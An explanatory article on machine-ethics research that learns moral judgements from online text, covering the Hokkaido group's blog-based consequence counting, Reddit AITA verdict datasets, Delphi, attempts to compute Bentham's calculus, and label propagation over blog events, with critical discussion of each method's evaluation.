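# Learning human values from moral judgements in online text

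## What it means to learn values from online text

Learning values from online text is an approach in machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave morally. Researchers collect what people have written about their own and each other's actions, work out which actions the writers or their readers treated as good or bad, and use the results to guide a machine. People produced the text for other reasons, such as to keep a diary, ask strangers about a quarrel with a flatmate, or vote on somebody's comment. A harvested judgement is a rating of an act as good or bad that a researcher takes from such text.

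"Stealing money" is an act phrase, a short description of an action to which a judgement attaches. Much of what people write about stealing money contains no moral opinion. A blogger might mention only that a former colleague stole money from the till and was arrested. The words "was arrested" are a consequence signal. They report what followed the act, and researchers use them as indirect evidence about it. If the blogger had written that the colleague "was happy", that would have been evidence in the act's favour. Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, distinguish this indirect evaluation, for which their example is "being sentenced", from direct evaluation, in which people state an opinion. Both are computer scientists at Hokkaido University in Japan, and their group began this line of work.

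The plainest form of direct evaluation is a verdict, a statement such as "that was wrong" made in response to someone else's story. The main source of verdicts is r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that commenters use standard codes, such as YTA when they blame the person who posted and NTA when they do not, with other codes for blaming everyone, blaming no one, or needing more information.

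How a community treats a post is also evidence of its values. Suppose someone defends stealing money from an employer, and other members vote the post down until hardly anyone sees it. The votes are an acceptance signal, even though nobody has written anything against theft. Replies and a moderator's decision to leave a post up are also acceptance signals. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, build a training method on signals like these but warn against reading them as endorsement. Power within the community and platform design also affect which posts survive, and the record overrepresents members who are able and willing to take part.

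### From a piece of text to a trained system

The methods differ a lot in detail but follow much the same steps. Researchers choose a source, find the act in it, read the signal, combine many signals into one judgement, and use that judgement, usually to train a system.

The source is a corpus, a body of text that a program can search. It may contain billions of words from blogs or a few months of posts from one forum, and the choice of corpus determines whose reactions are included.

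An act described in two words is easy to find in text, but with longer descriptions it is hard to decide how much of the surrounding sentence belongs to the act. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, quote the phrase "stealing money if you are bored" from the examples published with Delphi, a 2021 system that gives moral judgements on short descriptions. Discover magazine's report on Delphi, *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, mentions "stealing money to feed your hungry children" as a case where people might overlook the breach of the law. Similarly, Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) note that people condemn a thief who sells a stolen car, but judge less harshly one who uses it to drive a woman in labour to hospital. A program that searches only for "stealing a car" treats both cases as the same act.

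Reading the signal means giving each piece of text a label, a category such as "bad" or "author in the wrong". Some methods use a lexicon, a list of words and phrases each assigned to a category such as praise or punishment. The category determines the word's polarity, whether it counts as positive or negative. Other methods use a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort text into a fixed set of labels. On AITA, a simple search for the verdict codes supplies most of the labels.

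Researchers check such programs against labels that people assign by hand, using two measures. Precision is the share of the items a program puts in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of all the items belonging in that category that the program finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a program must do well on both to get a high score. For *Scruples*, a dataset of AITA stories, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) checked 625 comments by hand. Every comment their program had marked "nobody is wrong" expressed that verdict, so precision was 1.00. The program found only 86 per cent of the comments that expressed it, so recall was 0.86 and F1 was 0.92.

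A system can also return judgements for most acts but get many of them wrong. Rzepka and Araki (2012), in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, report that a version of their program that used a web search engine had a recall of 72 per cent, which here means the share of test acts for which it returned any judgement. Only 55.1 per cent of its judgements were correct when measured against the ratings of seven Japanese volunteers.

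One arrest in one blog is weak evidence, so researchers combine many people's reactions. The Hokkaido group's program, described in Rzepka and Araki's *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (2014), adopts a judgement only when more than two thirds of the people whose reactions it finds agree, and avoids the action when opinion is more evenly split. Forum researchers more often record how opinion is split. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) defines controversy as the share of verdicts on the minority side, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. If 18 of 20 readers blame the author of a story, the controversy is 0.1, and if 11 of 20 do, it is 0.45. A majority vote would give both stories the same label, which is why Lourie and colleagues argue for keeping the full distribution. Many of the situations in their data divided readers, and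 they think a model should learn to predict that division too.

What comes after depends on the system. Some of the Hokkaido programs train nothing and search the corpus afresh for every act. Most later work starts from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next or to fill a gap. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job. With harvested judgements, each example pairs a situation *s* with a recorded judgement *j*. Talat and colleagues set out the objective that training of this kind presumably follows, which is to make the sum

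Σ log p(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

as large as possible over all N examples. Here p(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to a judgement once it has the situation. In practice, training raises the probability of "it's wrong" after "stealing money", and the hope is that the change carries over to "taking cash from a coat pocket", which may appear nowhere in the data.

Learning values from online text produces a judge model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an act or situation. The model only rates, but its ratings can be used to train an agent, a system that chooses actions. The agent receives each rating as a reward, a number that scores what it has just done, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that score higher. Opinions collected online can therefore come to govern the agent's behaviour.

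An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then use the distance between two embeddings to estimate how similar the texts are in meaning. Gerard and Volkova used embeddings to test how well an acceptance signal predicts a community's preferences without any labels. They computed embeddings for a pool of Reddit responses, with no record of which ones voters had preferred. For each new question, they looked at the responses to the 150 most similar questions and predicted that voters would prefer whichever of two candidate answers was in the region where those responses' embeddings were more densely packed. Across seven forums, the prediction was right for 57 to 72 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model trained on explicit human preferences was right for 65 to 80 per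 cent on the same forums. The distribution of a community's writing therefore contains some information about its preferences, though explicit labels contain more. Accuracy also tended to be higher where voters agreed more strongly.

### The case for harvesting

The obvious alternative to learning values from text is to write the rules down. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, find this logical but observe that their robot would have problems with the verb "harm", because it would need some way to calculate what harms whom, and in which situations. Komuda and colleagues add that the law looks complete until someone asks whether the machine can predict the harm its actions will do.

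A list of rules also can't cover every situation in everyday life. In one of the Hokkaido examples, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner calls out "Baby is sleeping!" To infer that it should stop making noise, the robot has to connect cleaning with noise, noise with waking the baby, and a woken baby with an unhappy owner. A programmer is unlikely to have written a rule for this. Rules can also conflict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people one loves, and neither rule determines which takes priority.

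Paying people to judge cases one by one avoids having to write rules but is slow and expensive. Rzepka and Araki write that supervising GenEth, a system that learns from the decisions of specialists, would be very laborious and costly. In *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) compare the machine with a child, who draws morals from stories that parents and others tell. A machine with only a few human supervisors soon reaches the limit of what they can teach it, so they proposed letting a program find and interpret stories on the web by itself. Gerard and Volkova worked with support communities for people with eating disorders, where annotation has problems besides cost. Asking members to label examples raises problems of consent and could reopen old traumas, while outsiders may misjudge what the group considers appropriate.

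People's reactions to moral dilemmas are already online. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, or about thirty per dilemma. An ordinary annotation budget could not pay for that many. But the amount of text varies greatly by topic. In 2005 Rzepka and Araki found about 40.9 times more material on the web about what to do after cutting a finger than about what to do when one rules the world. They saw this as a possible safety feature, because a household robot could use the scarcity of text to ignore outlandish options. The same scarcity also leaves gaps where a mistake would be grave. Ten years later, for example, none of the sentences their program retrieved for "killing a president" contained a word from its lexicon.

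The Hokkaido group's most ambitious reason for relying on the crowd, given in their 2015 paper, is that designers avoid depending on a particular ethical approach or on moral rules created by one person or a small group. Designers also avoid the endless job of writing rules for whatever might happen. In their 2012 paper, the group wrote that the method follows no particular trend in ethics, requires no programmed moral rule and can in theory process any input. This reasoning draws on a comparison from 2005: people learn a language without studying grammar, and most people behave ethically without studying ethics. The authors asked whether it would not be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few". Jiang and colleagues give a related reason for Delphi. They argue that learning from many people's views on simple cases reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, although they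 concede that it does not remove that influence.

The Hokkaido group's system also relies on moral theory, even though it learns from online text. Its lexicon of social consequences draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people begin by avoiding punishment and may end with universal principles. Its treatment of emotion borrows from Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who proposed weighing acts by the pleasure and pain they cause. Theory now shapes the word list instead of the rules, which is probably a gain, since a word list is easier to inspect and replace than a finished moral code. But the choice to count punishments and pleasures still assumes that they bear on right and wrong.

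### Describing and prescribing

Descriptive ethics, as Komuda and colleagues define it, covers what people consider right, while normative ethics covers how things should be judged. For example, anyone with the data can check the descriptive claim "Nine out of ten readers condemned stealing money", but counting readers can't settle the normative claim "Stealing money is wrong". Lourie and colleagues place their dataset on the descriptive side. Rzepka (2013) also takes the descriptive side in a seminar abstract, *Toward a Moral Judgement Algorithm Based on the Experiences of a Crowd*, observing that machine ethics researchers tend to begin from how things should be, whereas he begins from how things are.

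In rule-based machine ethics, a designer states principles and the system applies them to cases, while in example-based machine ethics the system generalises from many judged cases. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as "bottom-up, descriptive and example based" and contrast it with work that is top-down, prescriptive and rule-based. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi, contains examples labelled according to specified schools of moral thought, so a system can learn a moral theory from examples.

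Jiang and colleagues trace the example-based approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for ethics: put many cases to many people and look for the principles their judgements have in common. Rawls later argued that principles of justice must also be able to correct those judgements, in a back-and-forth that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi collects judgements but does not use principles to correct them, and they think machines will need to do both.

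Talat and colleagues doubt that a system which issues judgements can remain descriptive at all. A model that fits its data well only mimics the people who supplied it, yet its output takes the form "it's wrong", which is a claim about how people ought to behave. The 2025 paper helps a little by presenting Delphi as a predictor of what its US participants would say, and by releasing the data without endorsing the judgements in it. That defence works when a person reads the prediction and makes up their own mind. It works much less well when an agent uses the prediction as its reward, because the agent then treats what people happened to think as the standard for what to do. The Hokkaido group openly accepted this step in their 2014 paper, which traces the whole approach to an assumption that most people would express ethically correct opinions about the behaviour of others.

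The basic idea has changed little since 2005, when Rzepka and Araki proposed at a symposium on machine ethics that a household robot search the web for the usual consequences of an action and the feelings attached to them. Forum datasets arrived in 2020 with *Scruples*, which holds 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. Judge models followed in 2021, when *Can Machines Learn Morality?* introduced Delphi, trained on 1.7 million examples from existing datasets that crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) had labelled. Today's general-purpose language models have been trained on much of the same text before anyone fine-tunes them on it, which complicates research. To reduce the chance that the dilemmas and the crowd's answers were already in the tested models' training data, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment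 In Large Language Models* both used only AITA posts from January to March 2025, though newer models may well have been trained on those posts too.

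## Counting the good and bad consequences that bloggers report

The Hokkaido group took about five years to turn its 2005 proposal into a program that people could test. *Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version. The program took a short Japanese phrase for an act, searched the web for sentences that described someone doing it and what followed, and counted the emotional and social words in those sentences. If most of the words were unpleasant, the program treated the act as bad. All of this work predates today's large language models, and its scores are outdated. But anyone can check the method with pencil and paper, so its mistakes are unusually easy to trace.

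### Searching for what happened next

The program took an act phrase made of a noun, a particle and a verb. In a 2010 example, *okane wo nusumu* ("stealing money"), the particle *wo* marks the money as the object of the verb. A standard tool for Japanese split the phrase into its parts, and the program then changed the verb's ending. Such endings express much of what English expresses with "if", "because" or "after". The program tried five of the most common: *-te*, *-to*, *-node*, *-kara* and *-tara*. This produced five phrases that all mean something like "because of stealing money" or "if you steal money".

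These forms filter out sentences that mention an act without reporting what came of it, since someone who writes "because I stole money" almost has to go on to a result. The program searched Yahoo Japan for each form as an exact phrase and kept up to 500 snippets, the short extracts that a search engine displays under each link, so the five forms gave at most 2,500 snippets per act. It then searched the snippets for consequence signals, which in practice meant words from either of two lexicons.

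The emotion lexicon came from a dictionary that Akira Nakamura compiled over decades from Japanese literature. Nakamura sorted the expressions into ten classes, which the group thought suited Japanese better than Western classifications of emotion. The version that Komuda and colleagues used had 2,100 entries: dislike (532), excitement (269), gloom (232), joy (224), anger (199), fondness (197), fear (147), surprise (129), relief (106) and shame (65). They range from plain adjectives such as *ureshii*, "happy", to idioms such as *kokoro ga odoru*, "one's heart is dancing". Later papers give a total of 1,677 expressions, presumably because some belong to more than one class. The lexicon has more than twice as many entries for unpleasant emotions (1,175 for dislike, gloom, anger, fear and shame) as for pleasant ones (527 for joy, fondness and relief). Excitement and surprise can be pleasant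 or unpleasant.

Emotion words indicate whether people enjoyed what happened, but not whether anyone held the act against them. The group therefore wrote its own lexicon of social consequences, with five pairs of opposed categories modelled on Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

| Positive category | Entries | Negative category | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 18 | Reprimand | 33 |
| Award | 25 | Penalty | 15 |
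| Approval by society | 8 | Disapproval by society | 8 |
| Legal | 8 | Illegal | 8 |
| Forgivable | 6 | Unforgivable | 5 |

Punishment and reward, the concerns of Kohlberg's first stages, are fairly easy to find in text because people mention fines and prizes explicitly. But Komuda and colleagues knew that they are unreliable guides to right and wrong. If parents ground a child for a day for killing a hamster and for a week for eating sweets before dinner, the child will conclude that snacking is worse than killing. Assassins get paid, and accident victims suffer without having done anything wrong. The group planned to also consider the actor's motives and intentions, but the 2010 program used only the act's consequences.

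### From hits to a judgement

A hit is one occurrence of a lexicon word in the retrieved text. If P is the number of hits in positive categories and N the number in negative ones, the share of positive hits is

p = P/(P + N).

The program rated an act good if p was above two thirds, bad if it was below one third, and ambiguous in between. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki tried several other cut-offs and found that 40 and 60 per cent worked slightly better.

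The choice of cut-offs matters in close cases. For "telling a lie", the 2010 program found 61 emotion words, and the three largest groups were joy with 12, dislike with 11 and sadness with 10. Counting only those 33 words, p is 12/33, or 0.36, which makes lying ambiguous under the first pair of cut-offs and bad under the second.

The formula ignores the amount of text, so p is 0 whether the program has found three angry sentences or three thousand. To guard against this, the group had the program report a failure when it found fewer than three hits. The two-thirds majority that Rzepka and Araki described in 2014 is a majority of words rather than people, since a blogger who is sad in two sentences can contribute two hits.

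Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) describe an earlier, more complicated version of the rule. The program ranked the categories by number of hits and used up to three of the largest. It used only the largest if that category had more than half of all hits, the two largest if together they had more than half, and all three otherwise. It classified the act as good if two thirds of the categories it used were positive, bad if two thirds were negative, and ambiguous otherwise.

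The 2010 results show how this would work. For "stealing money" the program found nine emotion words, including three for anger, two for sadness and one for fear. Anger and sadness together make up more than half of the hits, so these two categories decide the result, and both are negative. *Automatically Annotating A Five-Billion-Word Corpus of Japanese Blogs* (Ptaszynski, Rzepka and colleagues, 2012) lists six hits for social consequences of the same act, of which three concerned penalties and two reprimands, so stealing money is bad by either lexicon.

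The verdict on "Someone has killed a man" is much closer than it should be. The program found 97 emotion words, of which 32 expressed fear, 16 excitement and 15 sadness. Fear and excitement together account for 48 words, one short of a majority, so sadness has to be included too. If excitement is not counted as negative, two of the three categories are negative, which is exactly two thirds. That is enough for "bad" according to the text of the 2013 paper, but its flowchart requires *more* than two thirds, which would make killing a man morally ambiguous.

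"Killing 3 people" got only five hits, including two for anger and one for joy. Together, those two categories make up more than half of the hits and cancel out, so the category rule would again return "ambiguous". Komuda and colleagues guessed that the joy came from a review of a computer game, in which shooting three enemies is better than shooting two. If they were right, a single game review was enough to spoil the judgement.

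Other results depend on whose feelings the sentences report. "To fire somebody" returned fear (7 of 40 hits), joy (6), excitement (6) and relief (5), while "to be fired" returned mainly sadness (6 of 25) and fear (5). Komuda and colleagues therefore wanted to look at each situation from the side of the actor, the person acted on and a spectator, but the count doesn't separate the three. For "deceiving a friend", joy was the largest category, with 6 of 14 hits. The writers may have been describing pranks or surprise parties, or been pleased to have got away with something. An act that hurts someone can score well if most of the people writing about it are those who enjoyed doing it.

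### The 2012 test

Yahoo Japan limited searches to 5,000 a day, and Ptaszynski and colleagues report that their program's internet address kept getting blocked because it sent queries constantly. They therefore switched to a stored copy of Ameba, a Japanese blog service. The copy contains about 5.6 billion words in 354 million sentences, taken from the pages of 60,658 bloggers. Each blogger had an average of 213 pages, so a small number of people supplied a great deal of the text.

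Even this was too little for the original method. When Komuda and colleagues searched the blogs for the "if" and "because" forms, they retrieved consequences for only six acts. They then dropped these forms and cut each verb to its stem, so that *taberu*, "eat", became *tabe* and matched many more sentences. The program produced answers for twice as many acts as it did when searching for the verb's dictionary form. But dropping the "if" and "because" forms also removed the requirement that a sentence link the act to a result.

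In 2012 Rzepka and Araki compared the versions. They began with 100 acts, many taken from textbooks of applied ethics, and included less questionable counterparts, such as "eating a cow" beside "killing a cow". After removing near-duplicates and most statements with no moral content, such as "sky is blue", they had 72. Seven Japanese raters aged 22 to 29, six of them men, scored each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). Acts with an average score below −2.5 counted as bad and those above +2.5 as good. The remaining 30.5 per cent were ambiguous.

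The blog version with verb stems agreed with the raters in 77 per cent of its judgements using emotion words and 70.3 per cent using social consequences, compared with 55.1 per cent for the search-engine version. Part of the improvement came from an easier test, because the blog version gave an answer for far fewer acts. On the acts that the faster blog-based program could also judge, the search-engine version was right 62.5 per cent of the time. The blog version with emotion words was still about 15 points ahead, but with so few acts that gap amounts to a handful of judgements.

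The choice of emotion words made a bigger difference than the choice of text. Rzepka and Araki reached 77 per cent after cutting Nakamura's dictionary to 145 common expressions. With the full dictionary, the blog version was right only 40.7 per cent of the time, because the old and rare expressions Nakamura had found in literature mostly added noise. A program that depends this much on a hand-picked word list is hard to trust outside its own test, and other researchers have looked for ways to learn the polarity of words and acts from data instead.

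The 77 per cent figure is also hard to judge, because Rzepka and Araki compared their versions with one another and not with a program that always answers "bad", which might have done quite well on a list with so many killings and thefts. The size of the test also varies between papers. It is 72 acts and seven raters in the 2012 paper, 69 acts and nine raters in the 2013 paper by Komuda and colleagues, and 68 acts and seven raters in the 2015 paper's account of the earlier study. In every case the raters were in their twenties and mostly men, a narrow group to represent Japanese moral opinion.

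The raters also interpreted the task differently. For "driving a car", Rzepka and Araki found that some thought of getting to work or taking people out, while others thought of accidents. A rater could find "eating a pig" ambiguous just from knowing that some people object to it. Only taking revenge and going to a love hotel (a hotel that couples use for a few hours) produced opposite opinions. Rzepka and Araki suggested replacing the bare phrases with very short stories, so that raters would judge the same situation.

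Ptaszynski and colleagues, from the same group, report a higher figure, with the program right for 86 per cent of more than 100 acts. In the same month, however, Rzepka and Araki wrote that no third party had evaluated the earlier work with the consequence lexicon. The 77 per cent figure at least comes from a comparison with other people's ratings.

### The 2015 revision and its errors

The blog version labelled six of the 68 acts good when the raters called them bad, or the reverse. Rzepka and Araki treated these opposite verdicts as the most serious kind of error. In 2015 they brought back the "if" forms, now fifteen of them, and searched the same blogs with three further rules.

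Under the first rule, a lexicon word counted only if it came after the act. Suppose someone writes that he was unhappy for a long time, but that after he married a nice girl his life changed for the better. The old program would have counted "unhappy" against the marriage. Under the second rule, the program divided a sentence into meaningful chunks and discarded it only if a negation was in the same chunk as the lexicon word. In 2013 the group had tried discarding every sentence that contained a negation, and the results had got worse. Under the third rule, a sentence that appeared more than once in a blog was used only once.

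Rzepka and Araki also did a good deal of cleaning. Japanese bloggers often end a sentence with an emoticon, so the program turned emoticons into full stops. It ignored very short sentences, very long ones, and those with explanations in brackets. The researchers removed some Chinese characters that had caused false matches and added words for bad outcomes that have little to do with Kohlberg's theory, such as "being killed".

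The revision reduced the opposite verdicts from six to two, removing all six old errors but introducing two new ones. The F-score fell from 0.467 to 0.445, a difference too small to mean much on 68 acts. The fall in opposite verdicts is more encouraging, but Rzepka and Araki had adjusted the lexicon after studying the earlier mistakes and then tested it on the same acts, so some improvement was to be expected.

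To make the test larger, the researchers also asked two male students, both 23, to write new acts and rate each other's, which brought the total to 207. But the students had seen the original list and tended to recombine parts of it, producing phrases such as "eating a car", for which no blogger had reported any consequences.

The 40 and 60 per cent cut-offs gave the best results on the larger set, but they don't account for the group's blog corpus containing more positive sentences than negative ones. Ptaszynski and colleagues labelled the emotions in the whole corpus and found about 22.4 million purely positive sentences and 12.8 million purely negative ones. If an act had no effect on people's mood, the sentences around it would presumably show the same mixture. Then p would be 22.4/(22.4 + 12.8), or 0.64, and the program would rate the act as good. The 2010 results included "flowers bloom",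 with joy in 56 of 87 hits. Comparing each act with the corpus average would have been safer than using a fixed number.

One of the two new errors was "preventing conception", because most of the bloggers who described its consequences were writing about how their pets had reacted. In *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*, Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009) had tried to sort actors into people, animals and things by searching the web for telling phrases. If there were enough sentences in which X "has lied", X was probably a person. This worked for 60 per cent of people and 90 per cent of animals. By 2015 Rzepka and Araki thought that even reliable sorting would not be enough, since people care more about what happens to their mother than to a stranger.

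The other new error was "preventing a war". The program had found few examples, and one of them was a complaint that to prevent wars it isn't enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The negative words "misery" and "tragedy" led the program to judge preventing a war as bad, although the writer was quoting a slogan about war itself. The sentence didn't report a consequence. The program had searched for the Japanese form *tame*, which can mean "in order to" as well as "because".

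The lack of usable hits for "killing a president" may have been an improvement on an earlier version. Ptaszynski and colleagues report that the earlier version found four emotion words for the same act, two of joy and one of liking. Both of its social hits were penalties, so the two lexicons contradicted each other. Rzepka and Araki proposed searching for synonyms of "president" or running a second search on sentences that describe the murder of a country's leader. This would help with rare wording, but not with consequences that people seldom write about.

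More text would not have solved every such case. For "killing a criminal", the earlier version found 39 emotion hits, including 8 for joy and 8 for excitement, and 561 social hits, of which 556 were for penalties. The emotion hits lean towards approval of the act, even though almost all the social hits count against it. But sentences about criminals are likely to mention punishment anyway, so many of those penalties may have been for the criminal rather than the killer.

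### Trying to compute Bentham's calculus

Simple counting doesn't measure how severe a consequence is, so a stubbed toe and a ruined life each count as one hit. Bentham had proposed weighing pleasures and pains along seven dimensions, a method now called the felicific calculus. In 2009, Rzepka, Masui and Araki planned to estimate all seven from text. They would begin with fecundity and purity, which concern the feelings that follow the first one, because their program already searched for consequences. They would have to leave propinquity, or how soon the feeling comes, until last. The final score might be the sum of the seven estimates.

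In 2013 Rzepka and Araki, in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, reported on how far they had got.

| Dimension | Bentham's question | State of the work in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong is the feeling? | In use: 24 words such as "very" add 0.5 to a hit, and 6 such as "a bit" subtract 0.5 |
| Duration | How long will it last? | A program that converts expressions of time into days |
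| Certainty | How likely is it? | A list of words such as "certainly" and "maybe" that add or subtract 0.5 |
| Propinquity | How soon will it come? | Lists of words for "soon" and "later", not in use |
| Fecundity | Will more of the same kind follow? | An estimate from the usual search, if there is enough text |
| Purity | Will it stay free of the opposite kind? | The same method as for fecundity |
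| Extent | How many people will it affect? | Planned |

The implemented parts were crude. The intensity rule counts "very sad" as 1.5 and "a bit sad" as 0.5, a three-to-one ratio that nothing in the paper supports. The more elaborate duration program returned 365.2425 days for "I am going to be busy for whole year starting tomorrow" and 0.4582 days, or 11 hours, for rain from morning till evening. But these figures measure how long the event lasts, while Bentham wanted to know how long the pleasure or pain lasts. A car crash that takes seconds, for example, can cause pain for years.

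Rzepka and Araki had word lists for propinquity, but work on it stalled because they had not agreed on the ethical question of how the delay before a consequence should affect the score. They had hardly begun work on extent. In slides for the same work, Rzepka and Araki (2013) put the words "Body Count Algorithm???" beside it, and a year later they mentioned a simple program for counting people and things. The slides left combining the modules to future work, and in 2015 the group was still working on applying the calculus. None of these papers gives a complete Bentham score for any act.

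The slides also use the example of cutting a finger to show why combining the results would be difficult. Of the words for feelings, 55 are negative and 4 are positive, which makes p about 0.07. But the program also finds a good reason for the act (the urge to make something) and a good social result (praise). Someone has to decide how much praise makes up for how much pain, because a blog search cannot determine that.

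To find reasons of this kind, the group added a third lexicon, based on William McDougall's classification of human instincts. It has 14 categories, such as escape, curiosity, hoarding and food-seeking. The program looked for these words before the act phrase, because the group assumed that writers usually mention a motive before a result. For 127 acts, the top instinct was right 75 per cent of the time, with a recall of 53.54 per cent. The mistakes included linking cheating on a partner to the parental instinct and travelling by plane to repulsion.

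Rzepka, the first author, was the only person who graded the instincts, so that figure measures how often the program's output satisfied one of its designers. Nine outside raters, seven men and two women, provided the standard for the emotional and social consequences. The paper gives a precision of 78.2 per cent for emotional consequences and 70.5 per cent for social ones, and the slides give 74 and 70 per cent, with a recall of barely a third. All these figures measure whether the program chose the right category, not whether its estimates of intensity or duration match what anyone felt.

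### Recognising acts that deserve praise

The group's highest score came from a narrower task, recognising acts that deserve praise. In *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories* (2016), Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki wanted a companion robot to recognise when to compliment a child, an elderly person or someone with depression. Positive feelings are a poor guide to when praise is due, because people don't expect congratulations for pleasant activities such as seeing a film.

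Three judges (a woman in her fifties, a male university student and a girl at secondary school) wrote 64 test acts. Half were praiseworthy, such as "helping someone" and "passing an exam", and half were not, such as "not to keep a promise". The same judges labelled 119 acts that a program had generated from common verbs and nouns, and the researchers kept the 54 on which the judges reached a majority without contradicting each other. There was no ambiguous category, so a single cut-off at 50 per cent was enough. This makes the test easier than the 2012 test, in which nearly a third of the acts were ambiguous.

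On the 64 handwritten acts, a list of 6,000 words with polarities from an earlier statistical method was right 63.5 per cent of the time. The emotion lexicon, with excitement and surprise removed because neither has a clear polarity, reached 84.4 per cent. The social lexicon, with only 134 words, reached 84.6 per cent, and the two lexicons together reached 90.9 per cent. The statistical list did better on the 54 generated acts, scoring 83.3 per cent against 68.9 per cent for the combined lexicons, but the researchers had built those acts from words on that list.

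Rzepka and colleagues reached their well-known figure of 94 per cent by adding one more step. They took a thesaurus that sorts Japanese words into categories of meaning and checked which categories were especially common in sentences about praiseworthy and unpraiseworthy acts. They then counted words from those categories as extra hits. With this addition, the program found evidence for 50 of the 64 acts and agreed with the judges on 47 of them, which is 94 per cent of the acts with evidence and 73 per cent of the whole set.

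The 94 per cent is probably too high even for those 50. The researchers chose the categories using sentences that contained the acts the judges had labelled, and they appear to have tested the program on the same acts. They also picked the combination of weights that gave the best accuracy. Both choices can reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and some of the categories listed as typical of unpraiseworthy acts look like such patterns, including birds, respecting, thanking and trusting. The 90.9 per cent without the thesaurus is better evidence, though it covers only 44 acts.

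All these tests used Japanese text and Japanese raters. In *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition*, Rzepka, Li and Araki (2018) began to extend the system to English and Chinese to explore whether a machine could acquire ethical rules that hold across cultures. They described their results as preliminary.

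## Scoring actions without hand-made word lists

The Hokkaido programs could score only acts that bloggers had described, and only by using words from a hand-made list. Other researchers tried to learn the values from data. They started with a few words or sentences that were clearly positive or negative and looked for a way to extend those labels to other text. Some used links between neighbouring sentences or words such as "because" and "but", and others used similarity of meaning.

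### Spreading polarity through blogs

An affective event is one that people typically find good or bad, such as watching a sunset or being rushed to hospital. Sentiment lexicons often miss these events because the phrases describing them contain no word for a feeling. In *Acquiring Knowledge of Affective Events from Blogs using Label Propagation*, Ding and Riloff (2016) set out to collect such events from 872,805 personal blog posts. They expected bloggers to mention a campfire in many neutral sentences but sometimes alongside an explicit expression of joy, and they hoped to learn from the joyful sentences how to classify the neutral ones.

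The researchers reduced each event to a verb with its subject and object, so that "They had a big dinner party" became "they, have, party", and kept the 40,608 events that occurred at least 50 times. They then built a graph, a network of nodes joined by weighted links, with a node for each event and each sentence. They linked each event to the sentences that mentioned it, with a weight of 1/*n* if the sentence mentioned *n* events. Larger versions of the graph also linked events that occurred in the same posts, and linked neighbouring sentences with a weight of 0.8, which the researchers chose by intuition.

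The seeds, meaning the nodes with a known polarity, were sentences. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets labelled every sentence in the blogs, and those it called positive or negative with a probability of at least 0.5 received a value of +1 or −1. All other nodes started at 0. The algorithm, called label propagation, then repeatedly replaced the value ψ of each node *v* with the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

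ψₜ₊₁(*v*) = Σ *w*(*v*, *v*′) ψₜ(*v*′) / Σ *w*(*v*, *v*′)

Here *w* is the weight of a link, and both sums run over the neighbours *v*′ of *v*. After each round the algorithm reset the seeds to their original values. It stopped when the values converged, or after 100 rounds.

Suppose three sentences mention a campfire and no other event, and two of them are positive seeds while the third is unlabelled. After one round, the campfire has a value of 2/3. The unlabelled sentence then takes on that value, which raises the campfire to 8/9, and both values climb towards 1. The unlabelled sentence therefore counts as further evidence in favour of campfires even if it expresses no opinion. Since none of the seeds was neutral, a neutral event stays near 0 only if its positive and negative neighbours happen to balance.

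Ding and Riloff tested each version by having three crowdworkers label the 500 events it ranked as most strongly positive or negative, excluding any that the sentiment classifier could already recognise. The largest graph labelled 90 per cent of its top 100 events correctly, and 82.8 per cent of its top 460. Averaging the classifier's labels over all the sentences that mention an event gave 86 and 80 per cent, so the graph added only a few points. Some of its errors came from shortening the events. It rated "we, have, weather" as positive because bloggers write about having *nice* weather, and the shortened event left out the adjective.

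These figures cover only the events the graph scored with the most confidence. Two years later, Ding and Riloff (2018), in *Weakly Supervised Induction of Affective Events by Optimizing Semantic Consistency*, tested the same graph on events drawn at random, and its average F1 for positive, negative and neutral events was only 0.467. Annotators settled on a label for 1,490 of the random events. Of these, 62 per cent were neutral, and the old method had little means of recognising neutral events.

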